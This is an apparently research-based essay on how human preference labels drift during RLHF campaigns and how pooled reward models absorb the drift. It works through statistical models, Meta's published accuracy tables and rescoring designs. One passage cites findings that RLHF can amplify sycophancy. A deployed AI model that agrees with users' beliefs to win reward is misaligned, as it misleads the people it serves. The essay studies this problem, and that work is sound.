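Dropping near-ties removes random choices but not a bias that labellers share. Suppose the difference labellers feel between two answers is the real quality gap, minus the style advantage of 0.5 for the worse answer, plus random noise. They rate the chosen answer "better", rather than calling the pair a near-tie, only if this difference exceeds 1 in either direction. At a quality gap of 2, dropping near-ties raises the better answer's share of wins from 82% to 89%. At a gap of 0.3, it lowers the share from 45% to 43%, because strong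 preferences are slightly more likely to favour the answer with the better style. It also discards 30% of the pairs in the first case and 46% in the second, so a later batch with closer pairs would contribute less to training than its size suggests.

The second change was an editing step, in which some labellers improved the answer they had chosen, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. The reward model was then trained on a ranking of three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. An edit can create a clear difference where the original pair had almost none, and it gives the reward model an example that is better than the policy's own answers. But the edited answer should rank first only if the edit improved it. Labellers can usually improve a clumsy summary, but they are less likely to improve a program they struggle to follow.

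Meta also made the prompts harder after each of Llama 3's six rounds of training and aimed them at the model's weak points, where one answer is more likely to be clearly better than the other. But because the prompts change along with the models, it is harder to work out later why the labels changed.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that recent reports disclose little about how developers collect human feedback. Chalkidis also notes that developers increasingly train on model-generated data. Meta, at least, still uses repeated rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, which the company assessed partly by how often people preferred their answers.

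## Can changed judgement be told apart from changed answers?

Suppose that in March, labellers compare answers of about 100 and 150 words and choose the longer one 70% of the time. By May the model writes more, so they compare answers of about 250 and 300 words, and they choose the longer one 30% of the time. Perhaps they have always liked answers of about 200 words best, or perhaps they liked longer answers in March and have since come to like shorter ones.

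Both explanations fit the labels perfectly, and more labels of the same kind, however many, wouldn't help to choose between them. A statistical model can't settle the question either, because its result depends on what it assumes about length. If it assumes that each extra word always changes an answer's score by the same amount, the result will be that judgement changed. If it allows for an ideal length, the result may be that nothing changed. To find out, the developer has to show May labellers some March pairs.

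If the developer also hired new labellers and revised the guidelines between March and May, the labels show only the combined effect of new answers, new labellers and new rules. The falling share of strong preferences in the Llama 2 campaign is ambiguous for this reason.

### Only shared pairs can be compared

Chen and Xia (2026) prove a general version of this point in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The usual measure of changed labelling is the difference between the old and new labels for each input, averaged over all inputs. If some inputs occur in only one period, the data don't determine how people would have labelled them in the other, so the average could take many values.

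Their alternative matches each old input with similar new ones and compares the labels across each match. This always gives a definite number, which helps predict how badly a model trained on old data could do on new data, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the example, it would match March pairs with May pairs and find a 40-point difference whether or not anyone's taste had changed.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare labels only on the kinds of input that both periods have in common. Their method splits a fall in a model's accuracy into three parts. Suppose a reward model trained on March labels is 72% accurate on March pairs and 57% accurate on May pairs. On the kinds of pair common to both months, it predicts 70% of March labels and 62% of May labels. The 15-point fall then breaks down as follows:

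- 2 points (72% to 70%) because hard pairs that already existed in March became more common
- 8 points (70% to 62%) because people labelled the shared kinds of pair differently
- 5 points (62% to 57%) because some May pairs were unlike anything common in March

To find the shared inputs, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which period an input came from, and give most weight to inputs that are hard to classify. If each batch comes from a new model with a recognisable style, the classifier may always be right, leaving no shared inputs to compare. The developer could get more overlap by comparing pairs on only a few features, such as length. But if the new answers also differ in tone, and tone isn't one of those features, the effect of tone will look like changed judgement.

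### Four reward models and four batches

Meta published unusually detailed data on this in *CharacterFlywheel*, its report on the chat characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After collecting each of four batches of labels in late 2024, Meta trained a reward model on all the labels so far and measured its accuracy on every batch, including later ones. These results cover "static" chats, in which labellers read an existing conversation and judged possible final replies.

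| Training labels up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy was 71.5–75.4% on batches included in training but only 55.5–61.9% on later ones, where guessing would score 50%. In interactive chats, where labellers themselves talked to the character and judged its replies turn by turn, accuracy was 61–67% on included batches and 50–55% on later ones.

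The September model's accuracy fell 15 points on a batch dated 25 days later, then stayed near that level on the next two batches. If labellers' judgement had drifted steadily, accuracy should have kept falling.

Changed judgement alone could have caused the drop in accuracy from 72.5% to 57.2% only if labellers had reversed their usual choice on about a third of pairs. No single set of scores can fit both the old and the new choices on those pairs, so a reward model can gain accuracy on one batch only by losing it on the other. A model trained on both batches would therefore average 50% on the reversed pairs and about 65% overall, but the October model averaged 72% across the September and October batches.

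Accuracy on the oldest batch rose after later labels were added, from 72.5% to 74.2% for static chats and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. This is evidence against widespread conflict between batches. A smaller conflict could still exist, because a reversal on one pair in ten would lower accuracy by only about 2 points. Meta doesn't give the number of test pairs, but with 1,000 per batch, sampling error alone could shift each figure by nearly 3 points either way.

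### The same judges, but different answers

A reward model can fail on new answers even if labellers never change their minds. This is partly because the best-fitting scores depend on which policy produced the answers, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

For example, suppose labellers prefer thorough answers to plain ones 80% of the time, and plain answers to jokey ones 80% of the time. But they prefer jokey answers to thorough ones 60% of the time. A reward model trained only on the first two comparisons would give thorough answers the highest score and predict that they beat jokey ones 94% of the time. If the next policy writes only thorough and jokey answers, the reward model will mispredict most of the new labels.

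A developer could test whether changed answers are enough to explain a drop like Meta's. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates repeated rounds of training with a large, fixed reward model in place of human labellers, so the judge stays the same between rounds. Meta could likewise have a fixed model label all four of its batches, then train and test new reward models on those labels. If accuracy on later batches still fell by 15 points, changed answers could explain the drop without any change in the human labellers.

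### How a conflict could stay hidden

The argument about reversed pairs assumes that the reward model can't identify which batch a pair came from. But Meta's reward models started from a 70-billion-parameter language model, which could easily detect differences in style. Meta also released a new version of its chat model between consecutive batches: version 10 on 30 September, version 11 on 25 October and version 12 on 25 November.

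A reward model might therefore learn to favour playful replies in the style of version 9 and penalise those in the style of version 11. It could then fit contradictory labels from both batches, and its accuracy on old batches would still be high. The developer would notice the problem only when a new policy mixed the two styles, or when current labellers judged some of the old pairs. This may not have happened at Meta, because some of its answers came from a pool of models and others from prompts that asked a model to rewrite a reply, so the batches may have overlapped in style.

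Meta explains the lack of conflict more simply, saying that it kept its guidelines consistent and adjusted them as little as possible. But elsewhere its report says that the questions labellers answered about each reply "evolved" in response to user feedback, new features and the model's mistakes. Two questions stayed throughout: whether the reply was an unnecessary refusal, and whether it repeated a stock phrase or pattern. Version 10 could also add an image to a conversation unprompted, so the kind of reply being labelled may have changed between the September and October batches.

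Meta also revised its emoji guidance after version 12 used too many emojis. That version came out on 25 November, so only the December batch could reflect the revision. The reward model trained on that batch did better on November's pairs than the previous one (75.4%, up from 72.5%), so the new guidance caused no visible conflict with November's labels. But Meta filtered its pairs to limit differences in features such as emoji count and length, so there may have been few pairs in which emojis could decide the choice. If so, a contradiction about emojis would hardly affect accuracy.

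### Three labellers for every pair

Another experiment in the same report suggests that accuracy on ordinary labels is a poor guide to what a reward model has learned. Three labellers independently judged each pair in a set from user conversations. Meta trained reward models on different versions of these labels, then tested them against one randomly chosen label per pair and, separately, on only the pairs where all three labellers agreed.

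| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training improved accuracy by about 4 points on unanimous pairs, but hardly at all on single labels. Randomness in labellers' choices explains part of the difference. With a score gap of 1, a single labeller picks the better answer 73% of the time, while three independent labellers who all agree pick it 95% of the time. A 4-point gain on unanimous pairs would then be only about 2 points on single labels, and even less if the answers were closer in quality.

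The experiment also raises a doubt about the table of batches. In the experiment, Meta trained and tested models on separate parts of the data, and they scored about 60% on single labels. In the table, reward models scored over 70% on the batches they had trained on and about 60% or less on the rest. Meta doesn't say whether it kept the table's test pairs out of training. If those pairs were used in training, the reward models may have memorized some of the labels, which would exaggerate the drop on later batches and hide conflicts between earlier ones. But the two tests used different samples, so the similar scores of about 60% could be a coincidence.

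Testing only on unanimous pairs removes a lot of noise, but like any measure of agreement between labellers, it can't reveal a change they all share.

### Marking last year's papers again

Exam boards have the same problem when they reuse a question that needs a human marker. If this year's scores are higher, the students may be better or the markers may be more lenient. In 1999 Tate proposed having this year's markers rescore a sample of last year's answers, so that the same people judge both groups.

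Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, tried this on a US licensing test for educators. They mixed written answers from about 500 earlier candidates with new answers and had current markers score them all. They then used the results to judge cheaper methods. When they assumed that marking standards hadn't changed, their comparisons of scores between the two occasions had large errors.

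Linking the two occasions by the multiple-choice questions alone was also inadequate and gave an error of more than half a point. Those questions don't depend on a marker's standards, but they measure somewhat different skills from the written ones. A developer could make a similar mistake by checking only that labellers still recognise correct answers to maths problems, which wouldn't show whether their taste in tone or length had changed.

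Rescoring is routine in TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how each country's markers rescore 200 answers per question from the previous round. TIMSS also keeps the scoring guide for a repeated question unchanged. A preference campaign often can't keep its guidelines unchanged, so it needs a further step to measure the effect of new ones.

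### A design that separates the causes

In May, the developer could draw a random sample of March pairs and mix them with May pairs in the same queue. Labellers would see the pairs in random order, without being shown which month each pair came from, and the two responses in each pair would be randomly assigned to sides. The developer would also randomly assign each labeller to either the March or the May guidelines. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

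| Pairs | Labellers | Guidelines | Share choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | 70% |
| March | May | March | 66% |
| March | May | May | 54% |
| May | May | March | 58% |
| May | May | May | 45% |

Ordinary campaign data would contain only the top and bottom rows, which show an unexplained fall of 25 points. The other rows make it possible to divide up the fall:

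- **Labellers, 4 points.** May labellers chose the longer answer in 66% of March pairs when they followed the March guidelines, down from 70% in March.
- **Answers, 8 points.** Under the same March guidelines, May labellers chose the longer answer in 66% of March pairs but only 58% of May pairs.
- **Guidelines, 13 points.** On May pairs, the share was 58% under the March guidelines and 45% under the new ones.

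The new guidelines had nearly the same effect on March pairs, lowering the share from 66% to 54%, so many of the old labels no longer reflect what the developer wants. A rule that only covered a new kind of answer, like the earlier ban on mockery, would have left the March share at 66%.

Comparing the earlier and later choices of people who worked in both months shows how much of the 4-point difference between labellers came from turnover. It is harder to tell whether experience or exposure to better answers changed their judgement. New recruits who judge old pairs before seeing any of the latest answers would provide a useful comparison, although they may already have formed expectations by using chatbots at home.

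The blinding won't be perfect, because labellers may recognise an older model's style. Seeing old and new answers together may also make the old ones look worse than they would on their own. Separate sessions would avoid that contrast, but labellers' tiredness and mood would again differ between sessions. Mixing the pairs is probably the better choice, because a lower opinion of both answers in a pair shouldn't change which one a labeller prefers.

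### Who gets which guidelines, and which old pairs to use

Each labeller should follow only one version of the guidelines during the test, since people can't easily forget a rule they applied an hour ago. The developer should therefore run the test when the revision comes in, and keep half the labellers on the old version for a few more days. Labellers who have already worked under the new rules may not fully return to their old habits.

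Assigning guidelines by person limits the test's precision. Suppose the rate of choosing the longer answer has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across labellers. With 20 people on each version, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more, however many pairs each person judged. Measuring each person's change from their own earlier rate would help, because it removes lasting differences between people.

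The choice of old pairs can also make it look as if labellers have drifted. Suppose that, for every March pair, a labeller has a 70% chance of choosing the longer answer. To get a balanced sample, the developer picks 100 pairs where the March labeller chose the longer answer and 100 where they chose the shorter one. When labellers judge the same 200 pairs again in May, they will choose the longer answer in about 140. That looks like a 20-point shift towards longer answers, even though nobody's judgement has changed.

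Testing companies have had the same problem. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that standard statistics on rescored answers can mislead if the analysis ignores how the sample was chosen. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested a remedy in simulations. The method compares the later scores with second scores that other markers gave at the time of the original marking, separately for each original score, and it was the only one that worked reliably.

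In the balanced sample, a second March labeller would have chosen the longer answer about 70% of the time, whichever answer the first one chose. The May labels match that rate, so the apparent drift disappears. But most preference pairs have only one label, so the developer has to collect the second labels in March, before knowing whether anyone will need them. Without second labels, the developer can still compare overall rates fairly by using a simple random sample of old pairs.

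Selecting only the pairs on which three March labellers agreed doesn't avoid the problem. When the scores of the two responses differ by 1, a new labeller would match the three labellers' choice only 71% of the time, even if judgement hadn't changed.

The test needs few labels compared with a full campaign. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of labels that favour the longer answer takes about 360 labels in each group, if the labels are independent. Pairs labelled under both versions of the guidelines also show which kinds of old label tend to reverse, so the developer can relabel or discard those and keep the rest. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) warns that teams lose a lot of data after changing a labelling procedure if they can't convert old labels to the new standard.

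## What does one fixed preference model learn from drifting labels?

A developer who skips that experiment will normally pool all the labels and fit one reward model to them. If labellers' standards changed during the campaign, the model will be a compromise between the old and new standards, usually an uneven one. A batch's influence depends on which pairs its labellers judged. One batch can largely determine how the reward model treats length and have almost no effect on how it treats tone.

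### The equation that a pooled fit solves

A simple reward model can score an answer with a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy, tone and length. If d is the difference between two answers' features and θ is the weights, the gap between their scores is θ·d, the sum of each feature difference multiplied by its weight. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fitting such a model is logistic regression on feature differences. A real reward model uses thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text, but its last step can still be a weighted sum.

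Let θ_t be the weights that labellers really use in batch t. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the first answer with probability σ(θ_t·d). The pooled model has a single θ for all batches, so it predicts σ(θ·d). For each pair, the slope of the log-likelihood is d times the difference between the actual choice and the predicted one. At the best fit these slopes add up to zero. With plenty of labels, actual choices average out to their true probabilities, which gives

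Σ d[σ(θ_t·d) − σ(θ·d)] = 0, summed over all pairs in all batches.

The bracket is the model's error on one pair. Multiplying by d means an error affects the weight on length only if the two answers differ in length, and the effect grows with the difference. The fit balances the errors for each feature, so individual predictions can still be wrong. For example, a reward model can overrate long answers in every new batch and still satisfy the equation, as long as it underrates them in the old ones.

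When the weights have moved only a little, each bracket is roughly (θ_t − θ)·d times the slope of the logistic curve. That slope is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of choosing the first answer. Solving for θ then gives

θ ≈ (Σ I_t)⁻¹ Σ I_t θ_t, where I_t = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ over the pairs in batch t.

I_t is the batch's Fisher information, which measures how precisely its labels determine the weights. With one feature, it is a single number, and the formula is an ordinary weighted average of the θ_t. Information grows with the number of labels and with the square of the feature difference. It is also higher for closer choices because it scales with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.10 when the score gap is 2.

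For example, suppose half the labels come from March, when one answer in each pair was 200 words longer and labellers valued every extra 100 words at 0.4 points. The other half come from May, when the difference was 100 words and labellers no longer cared about length. A single model fitted to all the labels values every extra 100 words at 0.31 points, rather than the average of 0.2, because each March label provides nearly four times as much information about length.

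*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that when the Bradley–Terry form is wrong, a linear fit still converges to the model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average extra log-loss from using the wrong probabilities). Collecting ten times as many labels in the same mixture would only estimate the same compromise more precisely.

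### How tiredness can distort a trade-off

Suppose labellers care equally about accuracy and tone throughout a campaign, so both weights are always 1. The early policy makes factual mistakes, and early pairs differ only in accuracy, by one unit. By the last weeks the policy no longer makes those mistakes, and late pairs differ only in tone, again by one unit. The labellers are tired by then, and their noise scale has halved.

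No pair differs in both features, so the equation splits into two:

- Accuracy: σ(1) − σ(θ_accuracy) = 0, so θ_accuracy = 1.
- Tone: σ(0.5 × 1) − σ(θ_tone) = 0, so θ_tone = 0.5.

Labellers chose the more accurate answer 73% of the time and the one with the better tone 62% of the time. The model has no term for fatigue, so it can fit the lower figure only by giving tone half as much weight as accuracy.

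A new answer might beat its rival by 1 on tone and trail by 0.7 on accuracy. The true gap is then 0.3, so rested labellers would prefer the new answer 57% of the time. The reward model estimates the gap at −0.2 and wrongly ranks the new answer second, even though nobody's preferences changed.

Mixing the two kinds of pair in every week would have prevented this. Labellers would then judge half of each kind while fresh and half while tired, and would choose the better answer 68% of the time for both. Both weights would come out at 0.74. The scores would be too close together, but the trade-off would be right. (When pairs differ in several features at once, the ratio can still move slightly.)

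The falling noise scale in the Dutch train survey hardly changed people's trade-offs, probably because the pairs came in random order. Bradley and Daly (1992) suggest in an earlier version of that study, *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, that randomising the pairs removed any harm from fatigue. They add that the findings might have differed if everyone had seen the same pairs in the same order.

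Respondents set the order themselves in their Stockholm bus rankings, which show what can happen without randomisation. When the analysis treated all ranks as equally noisy, having to change buses mattered about as much as a 20% cut in travel time. When it let the noise scale vary by rank, changing buses mattered 2.3 times as much. Differences in noise may not explain the whole shift, since fitting separate weights at each rank improved the model again.

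A preference campaign is more like the bus rankings than the train survey, because the current policy determines which pairs exist and so the kind of pair changes from week to week. The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. If labellers become more consistent with practice, the model will give too much weight to the features that vary in late pairs. The size of these effects in practice is unclear, because nobody has published week-by-week noise scales for a campaign, and Hess and colleagues found no general decline in consistency even within sessions.

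Ignoring unequal noise makes the fitted scores less precise, even when the noise doesn't change the trade-offs. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows this loss of precision in the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. A fit that treats everyone as equally accurate gives less precise scores than one that allows for the differences, because it gives careless labels as much weight as careful ones.

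Noisier labels may also shift in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This compares different people, so it doesn't show that raters become more lenient as they become careless, but it is a reason to doubt that a drop in consistency affects only the noise scale.

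### When old labels outnumber new ones

Reversing a rule does more damage than tiredness. Suppose that under the original guidelines one unit of extra length is worth +0.5 points. When 70% of the labels are in, the developer tells labellers to prefer concise answers, and the value changes to −0.5. If every pair differs by one unit of length, the fit equation becomes

0.7σ(0.5) + 0.3σ(−0.5) = σ(θ).

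The left side is 0.7 × 62.2% + 0.3 × 37.8% = 54.9%, so θ = +0.20. The sign is wrong under the current rule. A policy trained on this reward model would write longer answers even though the developer had told labellers to stop rewarding them.

Overall accuracy would hide the problem. The reward model always predicts that the longer answer wins, which is right for 62% of the old labels and 38% of the new ones. On a test set with the same mixture it scores 55%, which looks like a weak but real signal. Only a test on the newest labels would show that the model does worse than guessing on them.

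The sign changes only when the new labels carry more information about length than the old ones. With equal weekly batches and a revision after week 7, that happens after week 14. If the new pairs are closer in length, differing by only half a unit, each new label carries about a quarter as much information as an old one, and the developer needs nearly 28 weeks of new labels to cancel seven weeks of old ones.

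This creates a problem for developers who balance the length of the answers in each pair, as Meta did for its chat characters. Balancing stops new labels from rewarding length by accident, but if the older pairs were unbalanced, it also removes most of the evidence that could correct the weight on length learned from those pairs.

Growing batches help somewhat, because they give recent labels more weight. The last of Llama 2's 14 weekly batches held 18% of all the labels, about two and a half times an equal share. But if Meta had reversed a rule at the start of that week, 82% of the labels would still have followed the old one.

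### Time as a hidden variable

Old and new labels contradict each other here only because the reward model doesn't receive the date. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the labeller's identity, the criterion behind the label, and the day of the week or month of the year.

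*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general reproduce the choices of a mixed group. For example, suppose half the labels come from attentive labellers, for whom answer A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C on the Bradley–Terry scale. The other half come from labellers who choose at random. In the combined labels, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. But any single Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two figures predicts 83% for the third.

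Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how the model ranks answers in an idealised case with unlimited labels, random pairs and a score for each answer that is fitted independently of the rest. The model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is called the Borda count, after a voting rule.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that starts from the same kind of equation as the pooled fit above. When every answer has its own score, the equation requires each answer's average predicted win rate to equal its actual one. Against a fixed field of opponents, the predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

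The Borda count records how often people prefer an answer and largely ignores how strongly. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equal groups who judge summaries, and the groups could just as well be three months of one campaign:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

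Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but the pooled model ranks them first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons against each alternative. Although the margin is tiny, a labelling team that switched from one strong preference to the opposite one could leave the developer with a policy that writes medium-length summaries, which neither preference favoured.

The ranking also depends on which answers labellers compare. In another of their examples, two equal groups disagree about which of two answers is better, and both groups place a third answer between them. Raising the third answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% makes the other two swap places, even with unlimited data. Doubling the temperature, which is the same as halving the noise scale, can also swap them. They analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference labels without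 a separate reward model, but they say similar results hold for RLHF.

Both examples matter for a long campaign, where the pool of answers changes with every new policy. But the Borda theorem applies only loosely there, because it assumes that the hidden context is independent of the pair. In a campaign the two are linked, since labellers mostly compare old answers with other old answers and judge them by old standards. The fit still matches each answer's predicted win rate to its actual one over its own comparisons, but an answer may have won often because its opponents were weak or because the rule at the time favoured it.

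Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average score if the hidden context disturbs all answers' scores independently and in the same way. Drift that makes annotators equally erratic in judging every kind of answer would come close to this, but drift in how much they value one feature, such as length, would not.

#### Two standards in one reward model

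Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real labels collected by Bai and colleagues. Labellers had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan's team trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They gave each model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

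| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. A reversed rule would probably cause a more severe conflict. The harmlessness labels concern harmful requests, so the text of the request helps indicate which standard applies. When a developer changes a rule about length, the same request can appear under both versions with nothing to show which one applied.

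A different kind of model, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, revealed the conflict without any record of the criteria. The range widens when similar answers get contradictory labels. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness, 77% when all were about harmlessness, and 53% when the two sets were pooled. Scoring answers by the low end of the range also reduced how often the model preferred harmful answers, from 32% to 13% in another version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

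### How a small shift grows during training

The shifts discussed so far are large, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how a small one could affect the policy. They suspect that labellers who work under prolonged strain, for example on prompts about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no direct data showing that any preference labeller's choices changed, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. But their arithmetic applies to a shift from any cause.

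Let p₀ be the usual chance that a labeller prefers one answer, and suppose that strain raises this chance by δ in a fraction f of the labels. The average over all labels is then

p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits both figures exactly would widen the gap between the two answers' scores by

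Δr = log(0.53/0.47) − log(0.50/0.50) = 0.12.

The same 3 points would add 0.39 to the score if labellers already chose that answer 90% of the time, because the logistic curve is flatter there and each point requires a larger change in score.

Training the policy then magnifies the gap. How much depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. An extra gap of Δr therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by exp(Δr/λ). This factor is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1. A factor of 3.3 moves two answers that would have been equally likely to 77% and 23%.

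The same step also magnifies real differences in quality. At λ = 0.1, a real gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148, compared with 3.3 for the shift. A bias of this size would therefore mainly affect choices between answers that the reward model would otherwise score almost equally. Such close scores may be common late in a campaign, when the policy's answers are all fairly good.

The odds for one pair also don't show whether the favoured style becomes more common overall. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated beliefs. To a first approximation, sycophancy becomes more common if the starting model's agreeable answers get a higher average reward than its other answers. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.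 By the same logic, validating answers would become more common only if they gain more reward for validation than they lose on other grounds, such as accuracy.

#### A thousand labellers worth 48

It might seem that a large workforce would dilute the effect of strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reply that labellers often share a vendor, a region and a schedule, so their judgements may move together. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this with the design effect,

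D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two people in the same cluster. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9. A thousand labellers who give one label each then provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for preference labellers, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

Correlation between labels doesn't change their expected average, so the expected shift is still fδ. But it makes the average from any one campaign likely to fall further from that expectation. For a share near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent labels and 7.2 points with 48. A 3-point shift would stand out a little from chance with 1,000 independent labels, but the developer would have almost no hope of noticing it with 48.

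This distinction matters less in practice because a developer runs a campaign only once. If 200 annotators at one vendor all lean the same way for a month, the reward model learns that lean, even if it would have averaged out over many hypothetical repeats of the campaign.

Campaigns usually have fewer people and far more labels from each, so the natural way to cluster the labels is by person. Suppose 40 labellers judge 1,000 pairs each, and two labels from the same person have a correlation of only 0.01. The design effect is 11, so the 40,000 labels are worth about 3,600 independent ones. In a related result, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in estimated Borda counts, and beyond a certain number of comparisons per person, the bound shrinks only if more people take part.

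### When pooling is still the better choice

Despite these problems, throwing away old labels can easily make a reward model worse. Independent random errors average out as labels accumulate, and old labels may cover prompts and mistakes that the new ones lack. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared ways of combining labels from successive rounds of training. Using all of them consistently beat using a sample or only the newest, and best protected against policies exploiting the reward model's errors. But the judge in that simulation never changed, so the comparison did not test the harm from combining labels made under different standards.

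*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that pooling M independent sources of labels divides the random variance by M but, in the worst case, does not reduce a deviation that all the sources share.

For a single feature, one can work out where the cost overtakes the benefit. Suppose n_old and n_new labels bear on the feature, its weight changed by Δ between the two batches, and each label carries information i. Using only the new labels gives an unbiased estimate with variance 1/(i·n_new). Pooling cuts the variance to 1/(i(n_old + n_new)), but adds a bias of Δ·n_old/(n_old + n_new). Comparing the two mean squared errors (variance plus squared bias), pooling is better when

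|Δ| < √[(1/i)(1/n_old + 1/n_new)].

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between two weights fitted separately to the two batches. So pooling improves the estimate of the current weight only if the true change is too small to detect reliably from the batches.

With 7,000 old labels, 3,000 new ones and i = 0.25, which is about right for close pairs that differ by one unit, the threshold is 0.044. If the weight on length started at 0.50 and fell below about 0.46, the developer would do better to estimate it from the new labels alone. A drop of that size changes how often labellers choose the longer answer by just one percentage point. The reversed rule changes the weight by 1, which is more than twenty times the threshold.

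The threshold is higher for rare features. If only 1% of pairs differ in how they handle medical advice, for example, the developer has 70 old labels and 30 new ones for that feature, and the threshold rises to 0.44. After a moderate change in standards, discarding the old labels would then do more harm than keeping them. Because the best choice can differ between features in the same dataset, keeping or dropping whole batches is a crude way to deal with drift.

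The threshold applies to the true change, which the developer doesn't know. A developer who dropped old labels whenever the measured difference exceeded one standard error would drop them about a third of the time even if nothing had changed.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, study the same trade-off for data that drift gradually. For a classifier trained on the most recent r examples, the error is at most of the order of

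√(ν/r) + rΔ,

where ν measures how flexible the classifier is and Δ is now the most that the data can drift from one example to the next. The first term shrinks as the window grows, and the second increases. The best r is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3). If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. A more flexible model needs a longer window, which partly explains why developers of large reward models are reluctant to part with old labels.

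Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal window without requiring Δ as an input. It starts with the newest data and keeps doubling the window as long as estimates from the shorter and longer windows differ by no more than sampling error could explain.

A developer doesn't have to choose between full pooling and separate fits. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a classical compromise, partial pooling, to differences between people. It moves each person's own estimate part of the way towards the group average. The person's own estimate gets the weight

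ω = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is how much people really vary and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. One adjustment for everyone gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points, separate adjustments gave 23.7, and partial pooling gave 23.3. The adjustments only shifted and stretched each person's scale, so they did not improve the model's ability to predict which of two answers someone would prefer.

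The same formula would work for batches, where it could apply to the weights themselves. Suppose the true weight on length varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a batch with 1,200 informative labels, the formula would combine 75% of the batch's own estimate with 25% of the pooled estimate. With 100 informative labels, the share from the batch's own estimate would be only 20%.

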